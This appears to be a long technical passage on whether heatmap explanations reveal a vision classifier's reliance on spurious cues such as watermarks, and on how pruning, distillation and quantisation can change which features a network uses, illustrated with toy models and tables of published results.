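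Guided backpropagation is the gradient method with negative values set to zero on the way back through each ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Neither method's maps changed when the model's weights were randomised, and both methods produced maps much like those of an edge detector, which uses no model.

The last row also applies to LRP's ε-rule wherever it is equivalent to gradient times input. When the input is a digit on a black background, multiplying by it produces the digit's outline almost regardless of the gradient. Taking absolute values then hides the changes in sign.

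Later studies found faults in the tests. According to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the outcome depends on how the experimenter randomises the weights. It also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient. When a picture shows only a single bird, there may be too little else to highlight for the test to distinguish between methods.

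The most damaging criticism concerns the measure of change. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C₂ is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C₂ is negligible, a covariance of 1 gives 1 and a covariance of 0 gives 0. Random noise has zero covariance with anything, so a method that outputs noise appears to change completely and gets a near-perfect result. Gradient maps of ReLU networks are noisy, which may be part of the reason they do well.

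Binder and colleagues also show that a partly randomised network keeps some of its old behaviour. They randomised all but the lower layers of VGG-16 and compared LRP maps from before and after. In both, the outline of a fish was relevant and the surface of a lake was not. If the lower layers don't respond to the lake, no later layer can use it, so a faithful map has to stay partly the same. When they tested methods by hiding the most relevant regions and measuring the effect on the prediction, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat the gradient methods. Binder co-wrote the paper that introduced LRP, which does poorly in the randomisation tests, but readers can check the argument about noise for themselves. Passing a randomisation test is weak evidence for a method, and failing one is a reason to examine the method further before discarding it.

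The watermark experiment is closer to what an inspector needs because it compares networks that learned a particular cue with networks that didn't. Clark and colleagues used three groups of networks, trained with watermarks mostly on dogs, with watermarks equally on both animals, or without watermarks. They put watermarks on test pictures and applied five methods, including LRP with the ε-rule and the αβ-rule. In all three groups, the average pixel under the watermark received about twice the relevance of the average pixel in the picture. This ratio was highest for the networks trained without watermarks. Among the networks trained with them, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 61 to 70% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the training watermarks were mostly on dogs or equally on both animals explained only 2 to 3%.

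Adebayo and colleagues had found the same kind of false alarm in 2022. When they gave tagged pictures to normal models, which ignored the tag, the heatmaps still scored between 0.41 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map marking only the tag. On dog pictures, gradient maps from the normal models were closer to that ideal (0.76) than those from models that relied on the tag (0.71). Guided backpropagation was the best of the four methods at marking a known tag, but it also raised the most false alarms on all three tasks, as expected of a method that behaves much like an edge detector.

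These results weaken the case for trusting a heatmap that highlights a tag, but I don't think they show that heatmaps carry no information about the model. Clark and colleagues took absolute values, so they could not see whether the watermark consistently counted for "dog" in one group of networks but sometimes for and sometimes against it in another. They also used only one type of network and default settings. Of the two models in the original horse study, only the Fisher vector classifier had heatmaps that highlighted the tag, and cutting the tag out of the images confirmed the difference. The tag's prominence alone cannot explain that difference, although the models also differed in many other ways.

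Scores for whole concepts may track reliance more closely. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut at four rates and checked whether its scores for the real concepts fell along with accuracy on clean pictures. The correlation was 0.85 on a set of faces and 0.82 on a set of everyday scenes. None of the three variants of PCBM, a competing concept method, tracked reliance dependably on both. The test came from the developers of the method that did best, but it is useful because it varies the model's reliance and checks whether the explanation changes accordingly.

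### Whether people notice a planted cue

Adebayo and colleagues also tested readers in their 2022 study. The 200 participants rated whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the classifiers relied on a planted cue. The researchers warned one group of participants about possible spurious cues but not the other.

Participants saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of a picture. TCAV scores how strongly a class responds to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. The third kind lists the training pictures that most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

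| Participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led participants to reject the faulty model. When participants were warned, only TCAV brought the median rating below the midpoint, and TCAV can test a cue only if someone has already named it. Heatmaps made participants less confident in the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. Those who saw heatmaps rated it one point below the normal model, with or without a warning, while those who saw only predictions never rated it lower. About half of the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, so specialists might do better.

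The same study examined heatmaps of pictures without the cue, the only kind available to an inspector whose data lack it. For three of the four methods, the maps of faulty and normal models had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by the study's scale. But an inspector with only one model cannot make this comparison, and would also need to know how much the maps of two normal models differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations when the cue is unknown and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective.

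A poor heatmap may be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned to predict a classifier's decisions. One group saw maps that marked whatever stood out in the picture, regardless of the classifier, and predicted the decisions less well than people who saw no maps. The task was not to find a spurious cue, but the result is worrying if ordinary heatmaps also mark mainly what stands out.

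### What a heatmap supports, and how to test the rest

A heatmap shows how much of one score a particular method, with particular settings, assigned to each region of one picture. A reader who inspects 300 heatmaps and notices no suspicious region can conclude only that none stood out in those 300. Claiming that the model does not use tags requires one of the tests below, because that claim is about how the output would change if the tags were changed.

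| Reason for doubt | Test | Sign that the model relies on the cue |
|---|---|---|
| The inspected pictures may lack the cue | Insert likely cues into pictures without them; also test on pictures from the place of use | Answers switch to the linked label, or accuracy drops at the new site |
| The cue has no location | Change the colour or brightness of the whole picture; if editing is impractical, compare accuracy by label and cue | Scores follow the change, or accuracy is low where label and cue disagree |
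| The method may highlight anything prominent | Remove the highlighted region and make an equal change elsewhere | Removing the region changes the score much more than the control does |
| The reader doesn't know what to look for | Compare accuracy by hospital, camera, date or other recorded details | One group does much worse, which suggests a cue to insert or remove |

An organisation can also test its inspectors by training a copy of the model with a planted cue and checking whether they find it without being warned.

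Group comparisons need enough pictures, but each rare group in Delzer and Bender's artificially biased validation sets contained only two. When groups are this small, inserting the cue into many other pictures measures its effect more precisely, provided the inserted cue looks real.

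## Why pruning can change which features a model uses

Engineers often prune a network, for example to fit it onto a phone, after someone has tested it for spurious cues. They then check that it is still accurate, but nothing in the usual procedure ensures that it still uses the same features.

### Magnitude pruning step by step

The usual procedure comes from *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), which set out to cut storage and computation by an order of magnitude without affecting accuracy. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, reviewed 81 papers and found that nearly all the methods in them derive from it. It has five steps:

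1. Train the dense model until it stops improving.
2. Score every weight. In magnitude pruning the score is the weight's absolute value, so −0.5 outranks 0.3.
3. Set the lowest-scoring weights to zero and hold them there.
4. Fine-tune the remaining weights on the training data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is small enough or its accuracy begins to fall.

The dense model computes f(x; W) from a picture x with weights W. The pruned model computes f(x; M ⊙ W′), where M is a list of ones and zeros that marks which weights survive, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and W′ holds the weights after fine-tuning. Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) used a typical pruning procedure in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*. They deleted 20% of the remaining weights, fine-tuned the network for 30 passes through the same training pictures, and did this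 16 times. This removed about 97% of the weights, since 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 0.028.

Step 2 assumes that small weights have the least influence on the output, as *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) explains, but a small weight can contribute more than a larger one if its input is large. For example, a weight of 0.3 on an input that is usually 10 contributes 3 points, while a weight of 1 on an input of 1 contributes 1. Some methods therefore combine the weight with the activation. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) adds that a small weight can become important after other weights are removed, but the program may already have deleted it by then.

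None of the steps checks which features the network uses. Step 2 depends only on the size of the weights, and step 4 rewards correct answers on the training pictures. The engineer then usually judges the pruned network by its accuracy, which is also how nearly all the papers in Blalock and colleagues' review measure quality. If the training and test pictures contain the cue, neither step 4 nor the final check penalises a network for relying on it. Park and colleagues make the same complaint about compression in general, saying that existing methods aim only to preserve the predictions.

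Common variants have the same gap. Structured pruning may score a whole filter by the sum of its absolute weights. Other methods score a weight by how much removing it changes the training error, but they measure that error on the same pictures. Some engineers prune during the first training run, so they never have a finished dense model whose features the pruned one could keep.

### Two models with identical scores

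Suppose two models for recognizing horses each have five weights. Some of the weights belong to shape detectors, which output 1 if the picture contains a horse and 0 otherwise. The rest belong to tag detectors, which output 1 if the picture contains a tag and 0 otherwise. Each model adds up the weights of its detectors that output 1, and outputs "horse" if the total is above 1.1.

- Model A has four shape weights of 0.3 and one tag weight of 1.0.
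- Model B has one shape weight of 1.2 and four tag weights of 0.25.

In both models the shape adds 1.2 points and the tag adds 1.0, so the two models give every picture the same score. A heatmap that divides up the score and any intervention test would also give the same result for both. Removing the tag from a tagged picture of a horse lowers the score from 2.2 to 1.2 but doesn't change the answer.

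Deleting the four smallest weights in each model leaves A with only its tag weight and B with only its shape weight. B needs no fine-tuning, but a tagged horse now scores 1.0 in A, which is below the threshold, so A misses every horse until fine-tuning lowers the threshold to 0.5.

| Picture | Either dense model | A after pruning (threshold 0.5) | B after pruning (threshold 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
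| Tagged horse | 2.2, "horse" | 1.0, "horse" | 1.2, "horse" |
| Untagged horse | 1.2, "horse" | 0, "not horse" (wrong) | 1.2, "horse" |
| Tagged car | 1.0, "not horse" | 1.0, "horse" (wrong) | 0, "not horse" |
| Untagged car | 0, "not horse" | 0, "not horse" | 0, "not horse" |

If every horse in the test set has a tag and no car does, the test set covers only the first and last rows, and both pruned models score 100%. But A now relies only on the tag, while B no longer uses it.

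The dense models differ only in how they store the two features, so no test based on their inputs and outputs could have predicted which model pruning would spoil. The inspector has to test the pruned model itself.

### When the test score reveals the change

Pruned A misses every untagged horse, so how much accuracy it loses depends on how many the test set contains. On the earlier test set of 1,000 pictures, where 95 of the 100 horses and no other pictures have tags, it scores 99.5%, the same as the tag detector. If only a fifth of the horses have tags, as in PASCAL VOC, it misses 80 of them and scores 92%. The loss is clearer in the horse class alone, where pruning reduces the share of horses found from 100% to 20%.

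A complete switch from shape to tag can therefore stay hidden only if the tag and the horse nearly always occur together. The PASCAL VOC tag does not meet this condition, but the source differences in the early COVID-19 datasets come much closer.

Fine-tuning may also prevent the switch when there are exceptions in the training data. Suppose most of the training horses have no tag, and the engineer deletes one weight at a time from dense model A. After the first deletion, an untagged horse scores 0.9 and the model misses it. Fine-tuning could correct this by raising the three remaining shape weights to 0.4. Two more rounds of deletion and fine-tuning would leave two shape weights of 0.6, then one of 1.2. The tag weight of 1.0 is now the smallest, so the engineer deletes it next, and A ends up like pruned B.

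But fine-tuning could correct the first error by lowering the threshold to 0.8. Untagged horses would pass again, but so would tagged cars, which score 1.0. If the data contain no tagged cars, the test score doesn't show this new fault, however many untagged horses there are. A smaller shift towards the cue can therefore stay hidden in data that would expose a complete switch.

### Does a smaller network prefer simple cues?

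These toy models show that pruning can increase or decrease a network's reliance on a spurious cue. Real networks might resemble A more often than B, since a network may need only one strong detector for a tag but many weaker ones for horses. This is a guess, and several of the published explanations are not much better supported.

Park and colleagues write in their introduction that heatmaps change after compression because the network has to fit its decision procedure into a smaller space and so relies on shortcuts. Their experiments measure the change in the heatmaps but don't test this explanation.

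Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, give a theoretical reason to take the idea seriously. In their simplified network, training eventually stops moving neurons that have learned the cue towards the real feature. Those neurons take up part of the network's capacity, so a small network might never learn the real feature. However, this applies to a network that is small from the start, whereas a pruned network may have learned to recognise horses before the engineer deleted anything.

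An experiment with planted cues gives little support to the idea that pruning makes a model rely more on spurious cues. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, trained networks to predict one attribute of a face, such as smiling. They added a small yellow square to most of the training pictures with that attribute and to fewer of the others, or turned the pictures grey in the same proportions. All the networks exaggerated the link between the cue and the attribute, the pruned ones only slightly more than the dense ones.

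But a network that predicts a single attribute may have plenty of capacity left even after heavy pruning. Iofinova and colleagues also trained networks to predict 40 attributes at once, without a planted cue. Pruning 90 to 95% of the weights slightly exaggerated links such as the one between gender and a double chin, and pruning more exaggerated them clearly. The predictions also became more strongly related to each other. On average, the other 39 predictions explained 31% of the variation in each attribute for the dense networks and 36% for the most heavily pruned ones. The researchers suggest that pruning leaves less diverse features, which then produce more bias. This fits the capacity explanation, but the evidence is correlational. Training the 40-attribute networks with a planted cue would test it better.

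Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, found "sweet spots" at which sparse networks were more interpretable and closer to human perception. This is some evidence against a general rule that smaller networks base their answers on worse features, although a network could have both properties and still rely on the wrong feature.

### Separate neurons for the cue and the object

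Pruning could remove one feature and leave the other if the network stores them in different places. LaBonte and Muthukumar found this separation in simulations when exceptions to the cue were common enough. With more exceptions, more neurons learned the real rule.

Qiu and colleagues had already found the same division in a network of 100 neurons. They also looked for it in image networks by retraining the last layer twice, once to predict the label from the real feature and once from the cue. Very few neurons had large weights both times. Retraining the last layer on balanced data made the networks more robust, mainly by shrinking the weights attached to the cue's neurons. This shows that changing the last layer's weights can shift a network from one feature to the other without adding new features.

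They also found that the cue's neurons persist after the network has learned the real feature well. An idealised version of their network shows why. Suppose the real feature contributes c to the score of the correct label, while the cue adds s when it agrees with the label and subtracts s when it disagrees. If the cue agrees in a share q of the examples, the average training error is

L = −q log φ(c + s) − (1 − q) log φ(c − s), where φ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

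For q = 0.95 and c = 0, before the network has learned the real feature, the error is lowest at s ≈ 2.9. At c = 3, it is still lowest at s ≈ 1.6. The network now answers correctly even when the cue disagrees, because 3 − 1.6 is positive, but the cue still lowers its error because most examples contain it. A dense model can therefore do well on balanced test data and still respond strongly to the tag, as both toy models do.

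Neither study pruned a network, so we can only infer how pruning would affect the two groups of neurons. Magnitude pruning should remove whichever group has the smaller weights. When exceptions are rare, that is probably the group for the real feature, because LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that its weights grow very little in this case. When exceptions are common, the weights for the real feature can become larger than those for the cue, and pruning might remove the cue first.

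Deep networks may not separate the spurious cue from the real feature so cleanly. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that no single layer was responsible for encoding the cue or forgetting the real feature, though earlier layers contributed more to the encoding and later layers more to the forgetting. For image networks, Qiu and colleagues limit their claim of separation to the last layer, so the two features may share weights in earlier layers, and deleting those weights could weaken both.

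### Why rare pictures may suffer first

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, explain the damage without reference to cues. They compare groups of pictures and derive an upper limit on how much a group's average error can rise:

R(a) ≤ ‖g_a‖ Δ + ½ λ_a Δ² + smaller terms

Here Δ is the distance between the dense and the pruned weights. The gradient g_a measures how quickly group a's error changes as the weights change, and λ_a measures how sharply that error curves upwards. Deleting the smallest weights keeps Δ as small as possible for a given number of deletions. But Δ is the same for every group, while g_a and λ_a differ between groups.

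Small groups tend to have larger gradients because, when training has converged, the groups' gradients, weighted by group size, cancel. If the cue agrees with the label in 95% of the pictures and disagrees in 5%, the smaller group's gradient must be 19 times as large as the larger group's. The limit on λ_a rises when a group's pictures lie close to the threshold. In dense model A, an untagged horse is 0.1 above the threshold and a tagged horse is 1.1 above it, so losing a single shape weight is enough to make A miss the untagged horse but not the tagged one.

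Tran and colleagues tested the theory on photographs of faces, where a group that made up 7% of the data lost far more accuracy than one that made up 42%. The formula gives only an upper limit, so pruning may not harm a group with a high limit. Untagged horses in model B lie just as close to the threshold, but pruning does not affect them. The theory can be used to choose which pictures to check after pruning, but a loss of accuracy on those pictures can have causes other than a spurious cue.

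*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a few neurons hold memorised answers for rare training pictures. Switching off one to three neurons at a time in a network trained on Waterbirds changed accuracy on the training pictures by up to 12 points in the rare groups, such as waterbirds on land, but by no more than 2.2 points in the common ones. Accuracy on new pictures stayed fairly stable.

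Magnitude pruning would delete these neurons last, because You and colleagues chose the neurons with the largest weights or gradients, and those with the largest gradients usually had large weights too. Removing them also had little effect on the network's answers for new pictures. The idea that pruning deletes these neurons and leaves the network with only the background to rely on is therefore the weakest of the explanations described here for a change in reliance. Memorisation was also far from complete, since the intact network got only 48% and 70% of the training pictures in the two rare groups right.

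### How distillation and quantisation differ

In distillation, the small network (the student) reuses none of the weights of the large one (the teacher). Park and colleagues used randomly initialised students with a half, a quarter or an eighth as many channels per layer as the teacher, and trained each one to match both the true labels and the teacher's outputs. Each student therefore had to learn its features from scratch on the training pictures.

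Suppose dense model A is the teacher, and every training horse has a tag but no car does. The teacher scores horses 2.2 and cars 0. A student can match these scores by putting a weight of 2.2 on either the tag alone or the shape alone. If the training data also include untagged horses, which the teacher scores 1.2, the student can match all the scores only by giving the shape 1.2 points and the tag 1.0. It then relies on the tag as much as the teacher does. The labels alone would not show how much the teacher relies on the tag, because tagged and untagged horses are both labeled "horse". An engineer could therefore erase the tag from some pictures and train the student on the teacher's scores for them, though the student would also learn the teacher's faults.

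Quantisation only rounds the weights, so the network usually stays close to the original. If we round model A's weights to the nearest 1/128, roughly what 8 bits allow for weights between −1 and 1, an untagged horse scores 1.19 instead of 1.2. Rounding to the nearest 0.25 makes the shape weights 0.25, so an untagged horse scores 1.0 and the model misses it. Rounding to whole numbers makes the shape weights zero, so the model uses only the tag, as it does after pruning.

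Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, compared pruning with quantisation by counting how many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes changed significantly in accuracy relative to the overall accuracy. They found 637 such classes after pruning 90% of the weights and 119 after the most aggressive 8-bit quantisation, and concluded that quantisation damages classes less unevenly. The difference is partly due to how heavily they pruned. Pruning only 30% of the weights gave the same overall accuracy as that 8-bit quantisation, 76.46%, and affected 68 classes. A test at their 5% significance level would also flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance, so the counts overstate the effects of both light pruning and quantisation.

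## Comparing heatmaps before and after compression

An engineer who kept the dense model's heatmaps can make the same maps for the compressed model and compare them. Several groups have done this, and their results seem to conflict. Compression moved relevance off the object in some experiments and made the maps tidier in others. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the groups measured.

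### How to compare two sets of maps

1. Choose pictures, including some that contain each suspected cue, and keep those that both models classify correctly.
2. Explain the same label for both models, with the same method, rule and layer.
3. Measure how similar each pair of maps is.
4. If somebody has traced the objects in the pictures, measure how well each map matches the outlines.
5. Repeat all of this with a control model.

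Comparing heatmaps can fail to show a real change if the pictures don't contain the cue. In the earlier toy model B, pruning deletes every weight for the tag, but the two heatmaps for an untagged horse match because all its points come from the shape both before and after pruning.

Heatmaps from before and after compression are hard to compare when only one of the two models classifies the picture correctly. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, looked at pictures that five networks classified correctly before quantisation to 8 bits but not after. The average correlation between the Grad-CAM maps from before and after ranged from −0.63 to −0.05, and they conclude that the networks had switched to different visual evidence. But their tasks had only two labels, such as pizza and steak. If each map explains the label its own network chose, one shows the evidence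 for pizza and the other the evidence for steak, so the maps would differ even if quantisation had not changed what the network uses to recognise each food.

The usual measure of similarity between two maps a and b is the cosine, Σ a_i b_i / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is 1 when the maps differ only in overall brightness. It can stay high after a real shift in relevance. If a horse and a tag of equal size receive 4 and 3 points in one map and 3 and 4 in the other, the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, even though the tag now scores higher than the horse. Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each map's average. A third measure takes the highest-scoring 20% of pixels in each map and divides the area they share by the area they cover together. Two unrelated maps would score about 0.11, because they would share 4% of the picture and together cover 36% of it.

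Park and colleagues also report the distance between the two maps after scaling each to length 1, which is intended to capture differences in intensity that the cosine misses. However, the scaling removes those differences. For any one pair of maps, the distance equals √(2 − 2 cos), so it gives no information beyond the cosine.

Two measures use object outlines. Point accuracy is the share of pictures in which the heatmap's hottest point lies on the object. AUC is the chance that a random pixel on the object is hotter than a random pixel off it. Similarity measures penalize any departure from the dense model's heatmap, even if that heatmap was bad. The outline measures avoid this, but they don't show whether relevance off the object is concentrated on a spurious cue or scattered over the background.

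### A control for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a network whether or not it has been pruned, so the control is the dense (unpruned) model, fine-tuned on the same data for just as long. Zhang (2026) used this control in *Sparse but Not Simpler* for DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Zhang pruned the model with Wanda, which scores each weight by its size times the size of its input, then fine-tuned the pruned models and the control for two passes through the training images.

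| Model | Accuracy | Same answer as the dense model | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 83.7% | 100% | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuned only | 81.6% | 90.0% | 0.89 |
| 70% pruned, fine-tuned | 80.4% | 87.8% | 0.86 |
| 90% pruned, fine-tuned | 61.5% | 65.1% | 0.59 |

After 70% pruning, the model gave a different answer from the dense model on 12.2% of the pictures. In the control, fine-tuning without pruning changed 10% of the answers, so pruning doesn't explain all of the difference.

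Adding a control can even reverse a conclusion. For each class, Zhang took the 50 most important neurons in the last block and measured how well each separated that class from the others. The average AUC was 0.853 in the dense model, 0.791 after 70% pruning and fine-tuning, and 0.773 in the control, which was fine-tuned without pruning. Pruning therefore appears to worsen class separation when compared with the dense model, but to improve it slightly when compared with the control. In a second transformer, DeiT-B, pruning lowered this measure even relative to the control. In 10 of 14 comparisons of neurons, learned features and heatmaps, fine-tuning alone had at least as large an effect as 70% pruning. Zhang's fine-tuning recipe lowered the dense model's accuracy by 2.1 points, which makes it a rather harsh control. A gentler recipe that lowered accuracy by 0.7 points still changed four of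 six measures at least as much as pruning did.

Other kinds of compression need other controls. If the engineer retrains the pruned model on the dense model's outputs instead of the labels, the dense model itself can be the control, because training it to imitate itself would hardly change it. For a student trained from scratch, I would use a full-size network trained the same way from a new random start. Quantisation without retraining needs no control for fine-tuning, but LIME hides random combinations of segments, so the engineer should run it twice on the dense model to see how much the maps vary without compression.

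### Relevance off the object after pruning and distillation

Park and colleagues say they were the first to show that compression can distort heatmaps even when the prediction stays correct. They trained VGG16 on PASCAL VOC 2012, compressed it in three ways, and compared the heatmaps with object outlines on 1,449 images, counting only correct predictions. In the table, LRP uses the positive-only rule.

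| Model | Weights | Mean average precision | Point accuracy, Grad-CAM | Point accuracy, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 15.22 million | 91.83% | 80.21% | 65.48% |
| Unstructured pruning | 0.53 million | 87.42% | 75.43% | 60.23% |
| Structured pruning | 3.27 million | 83.76% | 75.29% | 61.13% |
| Distilled, an eighth of the channels | 0.29 million | 76.91% | 67.26% | 53.43% |

For every compressed network, the hottest point of the heatmap fell off the object more often than it did for the dense network, and two other heatmap methods gave the same result. Switching from Grad-CAM to LRP on the dense network lowered point accuracy by 14.7 points, more than any of the three kinds of compression did.

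All the compressed networks were also worse classifiers. A network that gets worse at recognising horses may well produce worse heatmaps of them without having picked up any new cue. The distilled networks were at a further disadvantage because they started from random weights and saw only the 5,717 PASCAL VOC training pictures, whereas the dense network started from weights trained on ImageNet. Even a distilled network with half the channels reached only 83.75% mean average precision and 72.01% point accuracy. I suspect the missing pretraining explains a good part of this, and training a full-size network the same way would show how much.

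Park and colleagues avoided the problem of falling accuracy in an experiment on ImageNet. They pruned VGG16 in a single step, fine-tuned it for ten passes and compared its heatmaps with outlines for 4,276 images.

| Weights removed | Accuracy | AUC | Point accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.37% | 81.64% | 91.90% |
| 60% | 73.31% | 76.01% | 91.21% |
| 90% | 70.38% | 75.43% | 90.39% |

At 60% pruning, accuracy hardly changed but the AUC fell by 5.6 points. This is the study's best evidence that heatmaps can change while test accuracy stays steady. But the hottest point was on the object nearly as often as before pruning, and the average cosine similarity between the old and new heatmaps was 0.975. The change was therefore probably among the cooler pixels, not a large shift from the object to something else.

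The outlined pictures had no usable class labels, so the experimenters explained each network's top-ranked label and could not exclude wrong answers. They also did not fine-tune an unpruned model for ten passes. Going from 60% to 90% pruning removes three-quarters of the remaining weights and lowers accuracy by 3 points, but the AUC falls by only another 0.6 points. This suggests that fine-tuning, which both pruned networks had, may have caused more of the first drop in AUC than pruning did.

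### Training the compressed model to keep the old maps

Park and colleagues propose a remedy that adds a term to the training error while the compressed network learns:

L_total = L + β Σ_j ‖ M_s⁽ʲ⁾/‖M_s⁽ʲ⁾‖ − M_t⁽ʲ⁾/‖M_t⁽ʲ⁾‖ ‖

L is the ordinary training error, M_t⁽ʲ⁾ and M_s⁽ʲ⁾ are the dense and compressed networks' maps of the same picture at layer j, and β sets the weight given to a mismatch between them. The experiments matched maps only at the last convolutional layer and only for the label that the dense network ranked first, which saves computation. One version uses Grad-CAM maps and leaves out random channels at each step to prevent the compressed network from copying the maps only superficially.

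| Compression | Point accuracy, without and with matching | Mean average precision, without and with matching |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured pruning | 75.43% → 79.25% | 87.42% → 89.96% |
| Structured pruning | 75.29% → 81.08% | 83.76% → 89.07% |
| Distilled, an eighth of the channels | 67.26% → 79.12% | 76.91% → 80.86% |

Matching the heatmaps during training restored most or all of the lost point accuracy and also improved classification. The gain extended to kinds of map not used in training. Under LRP, the distilled network's point accuracy rose from 53.43% to 64.08%, close to the dense network's 65.48%. A simpler version matches the sum of squared activations at each position and ignores the label. It reached similar point accuracy after unstructured pruning (79.37%) but did less well on AUC. Part of the benefit may therefore come from giving the small network more information about location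 during training, whether or not that information explains a prediction.

A compressed model can match the dense model's heatmap and still be unsound. The extra term rewards the compressed network for reproducing that heatmap, whatever it highlights. If the heatmap highlights a spurious tag, the term penalises a pruned network that has stopped using the tag. An engineer should therefore correct the dense model before using the term.

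To check that Grad-CAM maps mark important pixels, the experimenters deleted the highest-ranked pixels from the pictures and trained a separate classifier on what was left. The classifier's score fell almost as much when the maps came from a matched student as when they came from the dense network. This shows that the deleted pixels carried information about the label, but not whether the student itself uses them. A spurious tag would also pass this test.

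### Tidier maps after moderate pruning

Other groups found that pruning improved the maps. According to *Smaller is Better* (Suwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025), *Less is More* (Weber and colleagues, 2023) reported that moderate pruning of VGG-16 made Grad-CAM maps less noisy, while heavy pruning made them worse. *Smaller is Better* adds that the earlier paper made no rigorous numerical comparison.

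In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) compared heatmaps from ResNet-18 at different levels of pruning on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. After each round of pruning, they reset the surviving weights to their values before training and trained again, so the pruned networks are closer to new networks than to compressed copies. Accuracy stayed between 83.1% and 85.6% with up to 70% of the weights removed. They measured how concentrated each heatmap was using the Gini index, which is 0 when every pixel has the same relevance and close to 1 when a few pixels have all of it. Gradient maps were most concentrated at about 10% pruning, and integrated gradients maps at about 20%.

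They also ran a removal test, which replaces pixels in order of relevance with estimates from their neighbours and tracks how quickly accuracy falls. A map is considered more faithful if accuracy falls faster. For integrated gradients, maps scored best at 50 to 70% pruning but looked noisier than those at 10 to 30%.

Zhang attributes a similar improvement on DeiT-III to a more fragile network rather than a better map. The test measures the area under the confidence curve as pixels are removed, and pruning improved the score. But pruned models also lost confidence faster when Zhang removed pixels in random order. The area was then 0.39 for the dense model, 0.32 at 70% pruning and 0.09 at 90%. The advantage of the real maps over random ones shrank from 0.18 to 0.14 and then 0.01. The fine-tuned control kept the full 0.18, so the loss came from pruning. Neither of the two studies by Suwal and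 colleagues reports a random-order comparison, so fragility may account for some of the improvement they found.

In a traffic-sign study, Suwal and colleagues removed only 10 to 20% of a network's weights or structures. They describe the resulting maps as clearer, but the measured concentration doesn't support this. The Gini index changed by at most 0.01 for VGG-16 networks pruned after training. In the removal test, most pruned networks lost accuracy faster than the dense network on American signs, while the curves overlapped on German signs.

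In the ImageNette study, Suwal and colleagues used CRAFT, a method that cuts pictures into crops, groups the network's responses into recurring patterns and estimates how strongly each pattern affects the output. For the class "parachute", the unpruned network relied mostly on bright canopies against clear sky. From 30% pruning onwards, the patterns increasingly mixed parachutes with water scenes and unrelated textures, and the background became more prominent. The network pruned by 30% also had the highest accuracy, so the test score did not reveal this change. The comparison covers only one class and was judged by eye, and nobody removed the backgrounds to measure their effect.

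Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023), in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, pruned bird and skin-lesion classifiers in 15 rounds. With 23% of the weights left, the Grad-CAM maps of a blackbird highlighted the background as well as the bird. By then the network was failing in general, as its accuracy on birds had already dropped from 84.8% to 48% when about 28% of the weights were left. The researchers also fitted a simple classifier to named concepts and listed the three most important concepts for each label. With 73% of the weights left, all three for the white pelican concerned yellow plumage. This may not mean that the network had come to rely on yellow plumage, because such lists can change when several concepts predict a label about equally well, and this type of concept method did not track reliance dependably in the earlier test.

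### Quantised networks and pruned language models

Rabbi and colleagues quantised the weights of five convolutional networks without retraining them. They tested the networks on pictures of pizza and steak and on pictures of two kinds of Bangladeshi vehicle, and reported only a marginal loss of accuracy. The table gives the average agreement between the quantised networks' heatmaps and those of the full-precision networks.

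| Network | Grad-CAM correlation, 8 bits | LIME correlation, 8 bits | LIME correlation, 4 bits | LIME top-20% overlap, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.799 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.963 | 0.831 | 0.692 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.825 | 0.556 | 0.432 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.384 | 0.284 | 0.168 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.228 | 0.109 | 0.143 |

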